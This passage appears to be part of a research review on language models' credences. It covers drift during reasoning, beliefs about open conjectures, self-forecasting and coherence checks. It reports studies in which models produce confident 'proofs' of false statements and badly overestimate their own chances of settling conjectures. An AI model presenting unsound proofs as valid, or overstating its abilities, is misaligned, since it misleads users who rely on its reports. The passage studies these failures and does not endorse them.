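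Ideal reasoning can also produce a jump like this. In the earlier multiplication example, the credence's last rise is about seven times as large as the one before it. The study scales every solution to start at 0 and end at 1, so its results show the shape of the change but cannot show whether the model ends up too confident.

A model's confidence partway through a solution helps predict whether its current answer is right. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) used 480 solutions by a Nemotron model to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics contest for school students. The researchers made the model give a trial answer just before each "Wait" in its reasoning. The higher its confidence, the more often the trial answer was right. They do not treat the confidence as a calibrated probability, and the 480 solutions cover only 30 problems, so the exact shape of the relationship is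 uncertain. The model also often kept reasoning after it had become confident, and further reasoning can replace a right answer with a wrong one.

*Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Zhao, 2026) used more problems but a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. After each reasoning step, Zhao sampled five completions and calculated the entropy of their answers, which is 0 when all five agree and higher the more they differ. On 1,319 school problems, the model was right 93.2% of the time when the entropy never rose by more than a tiny amount, and 81.7% of the time otherwise. On 500 competition problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%. In a pilot with 300 problems, the total drop in entropy did not predict whether the answer was right.

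An ideal reasoner's entropy falls on average but rises whenever a calculation counts against the favourite answer, so this result doesn't mean that uncertainty should fall at every step. Entropy measured from five samples is also coarse, since one differing answer raises it from 0 to 0.5. A steady decline may therefore partly indicate an easy problem, although Zhao still found an effect after adjusting for several signs of difficulty.

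A different measure, token confidence, is how sure a model is of each next token. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) uses it to select good chains of thought, for example by scoring each chain by its least confident stretch. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, tested that score on 8,000 chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. Longer chains are more likely to contain an unconfident stretch, and they are more often wrong. After Mallappa removed the effect of length, the score separated right from wrong chains no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.52 on two sets of problems.

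In a large sample of reasoning chains, token confidence dropped sharply at words such as "Wait" and recovered over about 50 tokens, and the dip had the same shape in right and wrong chains. This is a reason not to treat token confidence as a credence, since a model can be unsure how to begin its next sentence without being unsure of the answer. However, the chains all came from one very small model, and only 127 of the 500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare.

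The study most directly about overconfidence is also the weakest. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions with four amounts of reasoning, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama only without reasoning. Of 1,368 responses, 574 were usable. The paper's theory predicts that calibration error first falls with more reasoning and then rises. The reported error instead rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with a little, then fell to 0.050 and 0.015 with more.

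Those figures also conflict with others in the same paper. Expected calibration error groups responses by stated confidence and averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. It can never be smaller than the overall gap between mean confidence and mean accuracy on the same responses. Hiremath and Hiremath report an overall gap of 0.49 without reasoning and at least 0.245 at every other level, so an expected calibration error of 0.044 or 0.015 is impossible. Their results should carry very little weight until somebody repeats the experiment.

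### What a test on mathematical claims would need

A preliminary experiment by Kim and colleagues may be the closest thing to a martingale test on mathematics. They asked a 32-billion-parameter model to write a series of separate solutions to each of 50 school mathematics problems. They converted the solutions to vectors, averaged the vectors at each position over many runs, and compared each average with the one five positions later. The averages differed most early in the series and then became more alike, much as in the multiple-choice test. But the vectors can also change with the wording of the solutions, so this does not show that any credence drifted.

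A direct test could use arithmetic claims such as 487 × 629 = 306,323, half of them true. The tester would ask for the model's starting credence in two separate conversations, then let it reason and pause it at set points to ask for its credence in the same claim again. Each question should go to a copy of the conversation so that it does not affect later reasoning. If starting credences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and changes in credence have a standard deviation of 0.4, a test with 1,000 claims would detect an overall slope of 0.18 for change against starting credence about 80% of the time. This is sensitive enough to detect a slope of 0.05 per step, which compounds to 0.63 over ten steps.

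Drift in a model's credences is much easier to evaluate for mathematical claims than for contested opinions, because the tester knows which mathematical claims are true. The tester can therefore tell whether the drift corrected a poor first guess or made the model overconfident.

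## Credences on open mathematical conjectures

A computer can quickly check whether 487 × 629 = 306,323, but nobody knows how long it will take to find out whether an open conjecture is true. People who ask about conjectures tend to confuse three forecasts: that the conjecture is true, that somebody will settle it by a certain date, and that a particular model can settle it. In early 2026, a reasoner could sensibly have given a credence of 0.95 to the Riemann hypothesis, 0.25 to somebody settling it by 2028, and almost 0 to settling it with an hour of its own work. A disproof also settles a conjecture, so a model can expect to settle one without thinking it is true.

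### What experts and models believe

Mathematicians are much more confident in some unproved statements than in others. According to Timothy Gowers (2023), they are extremely confident that Goldbach's conjecture is true and that pi is normal, and quietly confident that the Riemann hypothesis is true. They also think it almost certain that P ≠ NP, meaning that there are problems a computer cannot solve quickly even though it can quickly check their solutions.

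The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled researchers on P versus NP three times. *Guess Which Way?* (2024) reports that 61% of respondents believed P ≠ NP in 2002, 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, though some accounts give about 80% for 2019. Among experts, 99% believed it in 2019.

These percentages are shares of respondents, not credences. If every expert had a credence of 0.6 that P ≠ NP, all of them would vote that way, and the poll wouldn't show their doubt. A 99% vote therefore doesn't by itself justify a credence of 0.99.

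Published answers from models often have the same limitation. The company Opper runs an "AI Roundtable" in which several models vote on a question and give reasons. In *Riemann Hypothesis is more likely to be*, a session from before the proof, all six models voted for "true" over "false" and "impossible to prove under ZFC" (the standard axioms of set theory). With three options, a model could vote for the most likely one while giving it a credence only just above 1/3. The options also overlap. If the Riemann hypothesis were false, a long enough calculation could find a counterexample, so the hypothesis would have to be true if ZFC could neither prove nor refute it.

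A small change of wording can lead a model to answer whether a conjecture has been proved instead of whether it is true. Opper's *Why all zeros in the Riemman z function have Re = 1/2?* treats the Riemann hypothesis as a fact. All four models voted "No", and GPT-5.4's explanation was that the hypothesis was still unproved. In Opper's *Does the Collatz Conjecture always converge at 1?*, three of four models voted "Yes", but GPT-5.4 voted "No", with the explanation that "always" requires a proof. Opper's *P=NP?* offered "I don't know" as an option, and two of three models chose it.

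These votes don't necessarily mean that a model doubts the conjecture. A tester who wants a credence should ask for the probability that the claim is true, whether or not anyone has proved it.

### Whether models weigh the arguments

When models explain their votes on famous conjectures, they rely heavily on what mathematicians think. Llama 4 Scout justified its vote for the Riemann hypothesis by citing numerical checks and many mathematicians' belief that it is true. In three Opper sessions on P versus NP, models said that most experts believe P ≠ NP, but their estimates of the share varied. One model put it at about 80%, Gemini 3.1 Pro put it at 85–90% in another session, and the figure in the third was "typically 95%+".

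Deferring to experts is reasonable, but it risks counting the same evidence twice. Experts believe that P ≠ NP largely because decades of searching have produced no fast algorithm for NP-complete problems. A model that treats expert opinion and the failed search as independent evidence will become too confident.

The model that gave the 80% figure made a clearer mistake by citing the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) as support for P ≠ NP. ETH is the stronger claim and already implies P ≠ NP, so the argument is circular. This looks more like repeating the literature, where the two claims often appear together, than weighing an argument. But a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its vote, so a handful of such answers can't establish whether models weigh arguments or repeat the literature.

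The refutation of ETH in October 2026 allows a better test, using models trained before then. If P = NP, ETH is false. Suppose a model gives a credence of 0.05 to P = NP and 0.2 to ETH being false. On learning only that ETH is false, it should raise its credence in P = NP to

0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25.

A model that only repeats the polls would stay near 0.05. The details of the refutation could justify a smaller change, since the new algorithm is still slower than polynomial time. Testers could also use conjectures too new for anyone to have published an opinion on them, and check whether adding or removing a good argument moves the model's credence in the right direction.

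### Recently settled conjectures as scoring cases

A credence in a single conjecture is hard to score, because a score is only meaningful for a method applied to many conjectures. *What's the probability of the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2017) treats credences as the output of an approximation algorithm, and points out that if the hypothesis is the only input, the best algorithm outputs its truth value. If the hypothesis is true, a program that prints "1" would score perfectly without any mathematical insight.

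Three major conjectures were settled in the autumn of 2026. ETH was refuted in October. In November, the company Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on a certain kind of problem. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with Claude (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and confirmed the next day that the steps were valid.

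A fair score counts only credences recorded before the result, from models that could not have known it. The six votes for the Riemann hypothesis meet this condition, but they are not probabilities. A credence between 1/3 and 1 gives a Brier score between 0.44 and 0 on this claim. The votes also concern the same claim and probably draw on the same literature, so they amount to much less than six independent successes.

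The weights of an open-weight model from before October 2026 have not changed, so testers can still question it, provided it has no web access. However, testers now know the answers and could try different prompts until the model looks good or bad. Publishing the prompt before running it would reduce this problem.

The next table gives the Brier scores of a reasoner with the same credence in all three conjectures, two of which turned out true and one false.

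| Credence in each | Score on each true conjecture | Score on ETH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Any shared credence above 0.83 scores worse than always assigning 0.5. This is only weak evidence against high credences, because a reasoner who correctly assigns 0.9 to each of three independent conjectures will still see at least one fail 27% of the time.

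*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) lists two other famous conjectures that turned out false earlier in the year. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture in May, and in July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he said Claude Fable 5 had discovered. With these included, three of the five conjectures were false, and a credence of 0.9 in each would have scored 0.49. AI systems may settle false conjectures sooner than true ones, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, so these results don't show that famous conjectures are usually false.

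### Forecasts of when a conjecture will be settled

Experts have a poor record of predicting when open problems will be resolved. In the first P versus NP poll (Gasarch 2002), 79 respondents gave a direct answer about when the question would be resolved. Five named a year before 2010 and 12 named a year from 2010 to 2019, so 17 of the 79 (22%) have already been proved wrong. In *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson declined to narrow the date down even to decades, centuries or millennia. His answer looks sensible, since a proof depends on ideas nobody has had yet.

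Forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis erred in the other direction. Mantic's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* copies a small play-money market where, in February 2026, traders put 75% on no proof by 2028, 20% on a proof by humans and AI together, 3% on AI alone and 1.7% on humans alone. The rules require peer review and publication in a prestigious journal, so the November proof did not immediately decide the market. A date forecast needs such a rule because formal acceptance can come months or years after a valid proof.

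Visible progress on a problem is also a poor guide to when somebody will solve it. In August 2026, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that neither humans nor AI had made progress on the Riemann hypothesis. The article described a major advance by Claude on the distribution of primes. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis came about three months later.

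Models were more cautious when a question had a deadline. By May 2026, at least two models in an Opper session had voted that no language model would solve any Millennium Prize Problem before 2035. (The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP.) One of the two models argued that AI-assisted human work was more likely than a proof by a model alone. In Opper's *In your opinion, will Riemann Hypothesis eventually be proven (disproven) by AI*, which set no deadline, three of four models voted yes. The models that expected AI to succeed eventually were right, but those that voted against a solution before 2035 badly misjudged the pace, unless a proof that a mathematician found with a model's help doesn't count.

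### How often conjectures are true

Someone who knows nothing specific about a conjecture could start from the share of similar conjectures that are true. Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, come close to providing a sample for estimating that share. They collected conjectures from recent mathematics preprints, drew 200 papers at random and took one conjecture from each. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to prove or refute every conjecture, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro tried the unresolved ones, and GPT-6 Astra Pro tried those that were still unresolved.

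| Attempt | Proposed counterexamples | Proposed proofs | Counterexamples as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49 | 33 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 15 | 11 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 6 | 11 | 35% |
| Total | 70 | 55 | 56% |

Another instance of the same model reviewed each proposal, and 84% passed. A reviewer can make the same mistakes as the solver when both are the same model, and Jenne and colleagues warn against treating the figures as rates of newly solved problems.

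Even if all 125 proposals were correct, the share of true conjectures could be anywhere from 27.5% to 65%, depending on the 75 that remain open. The 56% in the table is not a reliable estimate of the share of false conjectures, because models may settle false ones more easily. If 140 of 200 conjectures were true, and models settled a quarter of the true ones and half of the false ones, they would produce 35 proofs and 30 counterexamples. Only 54% of the settled conjectures would be true, compared with 70% of all 200. Of the 135 still open, 105 would be true, or 78%. In this example, a failed attempt to settle a conjecture should raise one's credence that it is true. The falling share of counterexamples in the later attempts is consistent with this pattern, but the last attempt produced only 17 proposals.

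Many of the counterexamples may also miss what the mathematicians meant. One model used the trivial group, which has a single element, to refute a conjecture about numbers. Another called a single-vertex graph a "literal counterexample". Jenne and colleagues had a model review the counterexamples, and it judged that a significant portion of those from the first two attempts exploited imprecise wording, such as a missing hypothesis. If half of the 70 did so and the intended conjectures are still open, the possible share of true conjectures widens to between 27.5% and 82.5%. A credence in the written statement can therefore reasonably be much lower than a credence in the intended one, so a tester must specify which statement the model should judge.

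Nine of the proposed proofs concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled, although three of the nine contained an independent argument. Failed attempts often looked close to success, with a median of five to eight proved statements, depending on the attempt. Longer attempts and those with more proved statements were no more likely to lead to a solution the next time. Apparent progress in an attempt is therefore weak grounds for a reader, or a model reviewing its own notes, to raise a credence.

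Adamczewski's benchmark, from the research group Epoch AI, avoids doubtful proofs by requiring every solution to be written in Lean. Its 492 conjectures come from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), and a model may prove either the conjecture or its negation. With a budget of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them, or 30%. On a random subset of 100, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% with a budget of $200. A tenfold increase in spending raised the share of conjectures settled by roughly ten percentage points.

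These percentages measure a model's ability to settle conjectures, which varies with the budget, and not the share of conjectures that are true. The sample is also unusual, because the team that collected it had Gemini select conjectures that were suitable for automated proof and not famous. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and nearly half concern sequences whose entries list no references. Adamczewski expects that some of the Lean versions misstate the original conjectures, which probably makes those versions easier to settle.

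The benchmark contains good examples of why confirmed cases leave room for doubt. In 2013 Sun conjectured that, for every n, the numbers 2^k − k produce every possible remainder after division by n before k reaches a bound that depends on the nth prime. A model refuted this with the counterexample n = 550,172. Someone who based their credence on checking values of n up to a few thousand would have seen no sign of this exception.

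### Forecasts of a model's own success

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), is the most informative study of whether a model knows which conjectures it can settle. On 12 August 2026, they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. Half were to be lesser-known and half somewhat known, and the model had to believe it had at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving each one. It then gave a probability of success for each conjecture, and instances of the same model family worked on them until 1 September with web search, computation and parallel reviewers.

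The researchers excluded 13 of the 100 conjectures. Eight turned out to have been settled before the forecasts, two of them by the model while compiling the list. Five had no usable statement, including two that the model had "solved" only because the researchers' version left out a condition. Of the remaining 87, the model settled nine, and the researchers checked all nine in Lean. Some of the Lean proofs assume standard geometric facts because Lean's library does not yet contain them.

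| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model's mean forecast was 0.617, so it would have settled about 54 conjectures if its forecasts were calibrated, but its success rate was 0.103. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5 and far worse than the 0.093 from always forecasting 0.103. Its expected calibration error was 0.513.

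The model often treated a promising reduction as a proof. It gave its highest forecast, 0.90, to a conjecture that it had only reduced to a set of inequalities it couldn't prove.

#### How the selection exaggerates overconfidence

Keeping only conjectures rated at 0.5 or more makes the model look more overconfident than it may be in general. Suppose a model has a 0.3 chance of settling each of 1,000 conjectures. It cannot tell them apart, and it randomly assigns a forecast of 0.1 to half of them and 0.5 to the rest. Its mean forecast is 0.3, which is correct. If a tester keeps only the conjectures rated 0.5, the remaining forecasts are too high by 0.2, and the discarded ones were too low by the same amount.

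ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra may likewise have left out many conjectures that it rated too low, so the study can't establish that it is overconfident on average across geometric analysis. The request for 100 conjectures with forecasts of at least 0.50 may also have inflated the forecasts, about a fifth of which were exactly 0.50.

Selection cannot explain the whole result, however. A model calibrated at every level settles half of the conjectures to which it gives 0.5, no matter which others the tester discards. Even if all 87 forecasts had been 0.50, a calibrated model would have settled about 43. The study therefore supports the narrower but still serious conclusion that when this model gave itself a chance of 50% or more on such a conjecture, its real chance was closer to 10%.

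It is somewhat unclear what time horizon the model's forecasts covered. The researchers describe a horizon of one or two focused sessions, but the horizon in the original list was several weeks of work. They also don't report how much effort each conjecture received. More effort might have raised the success rate, but the rate would have had to rise about sixfold to match the forecasts.

#### Whether the ranking is useful

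The forecasts may still help in choosing what to work on. Their AUROC for separating successes from failures was 0.714, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The model settled 4 of the 17 conjectures it rated at 0.75 or more (23.5%) and 5 of the other 70 (7.1%).

This evidence is weak because it rests on only nine successes. If the forecasts were unrelated to success, the top 17 would still include at least four of the nine about 7% of the time. The successes were not independent either. One argument settled two linked conjectures and another settled three, which leaves about six separate ideas. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled related conjectures together, the 95% interval for the AUROC ran from 0.407 to 0.906, which includes the chance level of 0.5.

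Eight of the nine successes came from the lesser-known half of the list. Within that half, the ranking was better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.730. In the better-known half, the only success had a forecast of 0.50, and the ranking was worse than chance, though a single success is very weak evidence. If anyone put more effort into the highly rated conjectures, that would also explain some of the apparent skill.

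Even taken at face value, the ranking adds little to a constant forecast with the right average. Replacing each forecast with its group's success rate, the most favourable correction possible in hindsight, gives a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.093 for the constant forecast. Nearly all of the original error came from forecasts that were too high overall.

Jenne and colleagues found a similarly weak signal in a different sample when they had a model rate how likely each conjecture was to be solved soon. The mean rating was 0.34 for conjectures that later received a proposed proof and 0.26 for those that stayed unresolved, and the two groups' ratings overlapped a lot.

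Models can also underestimate what AI can do. In Opper's *リーマン予想を解いてください* (Japanese for "Please solve the Riemann hypothesis"), a session from June 2026 or earlier, all six models voted "No". Declining was reasonable, since none of them could have produced a proof on the spot. But Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote that no AI had the capability, which is a claim about every system, including unreleased ones it had no information about. Forecasts of a model's own success and of what any AI can do therefore need separate questions.

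### False statements presented as theorems

In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) tested what language models do when asked to prove false statements. They altered problems from 2025 mathematics competitions to produce 504 plausible but false theorems, and an expert checked each one. GPT-5 supplied a "proof" for 29% of them and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 70%. These results bear on credences because a model's willingness to prove a statement is sometimes taken as a sign that it believes the statement.

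GPT-5 made this mistake more often on harder problems. Among problems that required a proof, it "proved" 21.5% of the false versions when it could solve the original problem and 47.7% when it could not. The difference was much smaller for some other models, and almost zero for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Open conjectures are more like the problems GPT-5 could not solve, so its 47.7% rate is more relevant to them.

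*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a successor to this test called BrokenArXiv. Its makers took 87 results from the abstracts of recent research papers, changed each one to make it false, and asked models to prove the false version. A model passed if it identified the statement as false or reported that it could not prove it.

These results show how much a claimed proof should move a reader who has not checked it. Suppose the reader starts with a credence of 0.5 in a statement. Let f be the rate at which a model claims to prove false statements and t the rate at which it claims to prove true ones. After the model claims a proof, the reader's credence should be

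t / (t + f),

which is at most 1/(1 + f), because t cannot exceed 1.

| Model | False statements it claimed to prove | Highest justified credence after a claimed proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.3% | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.3% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.5% | 0.51 |

An unchecked proof from Claude Opus 4.6 provided almost no evidence about such statements, although the model answered 58% of research-level questions correctly on another test from the same platform. GPT-5.5 did far better than its predecessor, so this weakness is not inevitable in language models. A proof that passes a Lean checker, however, justifies a credence near 1 in the formal statement, leaving only the question of whether that statement correctly expresses the conjecture.

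The tests do not measure the models' credence in the false statements. The models were told to prove them, and a model could follow that instruction despite serious doubts. BrokenArXiv also contains no true statements, so a model that refused to prove anything would get a perfect score. Petrov and colleagues partly address this by reporting how often each model solved the original problems, which was 58.2% for GPT-5. To measure credence, a tester would include equal numbers of true and false versions and ask how likely each one is to be true, in separate conversations and before requesting any proof.

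The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, a related test built by mathematicians. It includes 99 problems that contain contradictions or allow no clear answer. A model should notice the defect, but these problems have no correct answer for it to assign a credence to.

Language models may show better judgement when asked an open-ended question than when told to prove a given claim. In *Gödel Test*, Feldman and Karbasi (2025) gave GPT-5 five new optimisation problems and withheld the answers they expected. On one of them, GPT-5 derived a different bound that refuted their conjecture. If they had asked it to prove the conjecture, it might have produced a convincing proof of a false statement. On the two hardest problems, GPT-5's incorrect proofs looked plausible until Feldman and Karbasi examined them in detail.

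## Coherence across logically related claims

Testers can't score the accuracy of a model's credence in an open conjecture until someone settles the conjecture, but they can already check whether that credence is coherent with the model's credences in related claims, because this doesn't require knowing which claims are true.

Suppose a model gives credence 0.3 to "n is prime" and 0.8 to "n is composite" for some large whole number n. Exactly one of these claims is true, so coherent credences in them would add up to 1. Given its credences, the model should pay 30 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if n is prime, and 80 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if n is composite. A bettor sells it half a ticket of each kind. The bettor receives 15 + 40 = 55 cents and pays out 50 cents whatever n is, which guarantees a profit of 5 cents on a combined face value of $1.

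With more claims, the best set of bets is hard to spot, but a linear program can find it. The tester first lists every combination of truth values that the logical relations allow. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if claim i is true in combination j and 0 otherwise, and let pᵢ be the model's credence in claim i. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each claim, positive for buying and negative for selling, so as to

maximise g, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ g for every j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

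The largest possible g is the arbitrage profit. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that it is 0 exactly when the credences agree with some probability distribution over the combinations. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) also show in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that the profit equals a distance, the smallest d for which changing each credence by at most d can make the set coherent. In the example, 0.25 and 0.75 are coherent, and each differs from the model's figure by 0.05.

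The tester decides which combinations go on the list. Only one of the two is mathematically possible, since n is either prime or not, and a bettor who knew which could win far more than 5 cents. The tester leaves both on the list so that the check doesn't require logical omniscience.

### Ten checks on forecasts

In 2023 Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed judging models by whether their answers are logically consistent, and showed that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-turbo gave inconsistent forecasts on simple checks such as negation. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, extended this approach to ten checks with a common measure of failure. They built sets of logically related questions from 242 prediction-market questions and 1,000 questions written from news articles, all about events in mid-2024. Models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini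 answered each question separately.

Their arbitrage measure assumes that prices move as the bettor trades, which keeps the profit finite without a cap on stakes. For a credence p in a claim and q in its negation, it is

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Credences of 0.3 in a claim and 0.8 in its negation give V = 0.013. Paleka and colleagues counted a set of answers as a failure if V was at least 0.01, which is about the value for credences of 0.5 and 0.6. V is larger when the same error occurs near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.89 and 0.01 miss a total of 1 by 0.1, as 0.5 and 0.6 do, but they give V = 0.057.

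In the table, the first figure of each pair is for the market questions and the second for the news questions. The last column gives the correlation between V and the Brier score across all the forecasters. A high correlation means more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

| Check | Condition on the credences | Failures by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P + (not P) = 1 | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
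| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same credence | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | P ≤ Q if P implies Q | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And | (P and Q) lies within the limits set by P and Q | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| Or | (P or Q) lies within the limits set by P and Q | 48%, 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| And–or | P + Q = (P and Q) + (P or Q) | 65%, 57% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| But | (P or Q) = P + (Q but not P) | 60%, 63% | 0.20, 0.63 |
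| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three claims | 30%, 54% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P is the weighted average of (P given Q) and (P given not Q) | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

On negation, o1-mini's average V for market questions was 0.07, the score a model would get by giving 0.63 to both a claim and its negation. GPT-4o did no better in a separate test. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) asked it about 100 uncertain claims and their negations. In 59% of cases, the two credences added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1. Some of o1-mini's failures may be due to faulty questions, since GPT-4o wrote the negations and compound questions, though a further model call screened them. The low failure rates for "consequence"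 and "and" are also less impressive than they look, because those checks test inequalities, which are easier to satisfy than equations.

The conditional checks were the best predictors of accuracy. One reason may be that a forecaster who gives every claim a probability of 50% passes the checks on negation, paraphrase and expected evidence, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. Results on all ten checks together had correlations of 0.62 and 0.49 with the Brier score. Error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with it, so most of the link between consistency and accuracy could be due to more capable models doing better on both.

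Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini's forecasts more coherent. Their program asked the model for the probabilities of a claim and its negation, then replaced them with the pair summing to 1 that a bettor exploiting the inconsistency would trade towards. If the model gave 0.3 for the claim and 0.8 for its negation, the program would report about 0.25 and 0.75. This reduced failures on negation, and correcting for negation and paraphrase together reduced failures on both. The corrections did not reliably improve the forecasts' accuracy or their results on the other checks.

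This is probably because the repair uses only the answers in one small set. Moving the probability of P from 0.3 to 0.25 makes it fit the answer for "not P", but the calculation doesn't use the answers for "P and Q" or "Q given P". A repair can even fail the check it is meant to satisfy. If three successive paraphrases get 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, averaging each with the next gives about 0.55 and 0.65, which still disagree.

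### Every relation among a set of events

Andrews and Sarkar used the linear program to test all the relations among a set of events at once. They showed 15 models a stock's returns over the past 60 days and asked about the next day's return, measured in standard deviations. Four ranges (below −1, −1 to 0, 0 to 1, and 1 or more) combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, each model gave a probability for each event in a separate session.

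In one case, GPT-OSS-120B assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The third probability should equal the sum of the first two, 0.7833. If tickets are priced at the model's probabilities, a bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one gains a third of the difference, or 0.011, whatever the return is.

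The average profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Under the distance interpretation, making Mistral's 14 credences coherent would typically require changing at least one by about 20 percentage points.

Models with lower profits also had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This correlation is weaker evidence of a link between coherence and insight than its size suggests, because the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. A forecaster who used the same bell curve every day would score about 0.205 if returns followed that curve. The models were probably close to the limit of what anyone can predict about the next day's return, so incoherence was one of the few things that could make their scores differ.

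Incoherence also reduces accuracy. In the example with n, credences of 0.3 that n is prime and 0.8 that it is composite have an average Brier score of 0.565 if n is prime and 0.065 if it is composite. The coherent credences 0.25 and 0.75 score 0.5625 and 0.0625, which is better by 0.0025 in both cases. Predd and colleagues proved in 2009 that replacing incoherent credences with the nearest coherent ones, in squared distance, always improves the Brier score by at least the average squared correction. Typical corrections of 14 points would account for the entire range of Brier scores among the 15 models.

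The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model. Adding 16 joint events about two stocks, such as both falling sharply, raised the average profit by 0.0024. Extra events cannot lower the profit, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. In the more closely linked sets, the joint events added up exactly to one of the single-stock events. Profits were higher in these sets, by 0.0010 with two stocks and 0.0021 with two days.

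Irrelevant remarks in the prompt had larger effects. One was "I had coffee this morning, by the way", and others mentioned a phone battery at 70% or a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Most of the remarks increased incoherence significantly, some by a factor of about ten. The gut feeling and an expression of optimism about the stock increased it the most.

Asking about all 14 events in one prompt reduced the profit almost to zero. The model evidently can make these numbers consistent when given the events together, but doesn't work out the related events when given only one. Averaging over five repetitions helped little, because 95% of its answers were the same every time.

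### Random variation and stable disagreement

Incoherence in other models can come partly from answers that change at random. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, measured this separately in seven recent models, with questions that require weighing an unknown cause. For example, a model might read about a source's track record and judge whether a report from that source is true. If the source is careful with probability 0.7, and its report is true with probability 0.9 if it is careful and 0.5 if not, then the report is true with probability

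0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78.

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared the model's direct answer with the one calculated from its other answers. The average gap was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. These gaps are much smaller than o1-mini's failure rates would suggest, although the questions are different.

Potash repeated everything in three wordings for some questions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps, about 6 points for probabilities near 50%. GLM's gaps mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, so averaging several answers should remove much of its incoherence. Gemini's gap on a given question stayed on the same side of zero across wordings, so asking again would not help.

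All seven models had gaps close to zero on the simpler problems when the prompt stated every probability. The gaps grew when the models had to turn words such as "usually" into numbers, and were largest for claims with several linked parts. This suggests that models are more coherent when they can calculate a probability than when they have to judge it, as with a conjecture.

Within each model, errors tended to be larger where gaps were larger, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because when two ways of deriving the same probability disagree, at least one must be wrong. On open questions, a large gap is still a useful sign that a credence is unreliable before anyone knows the answer.

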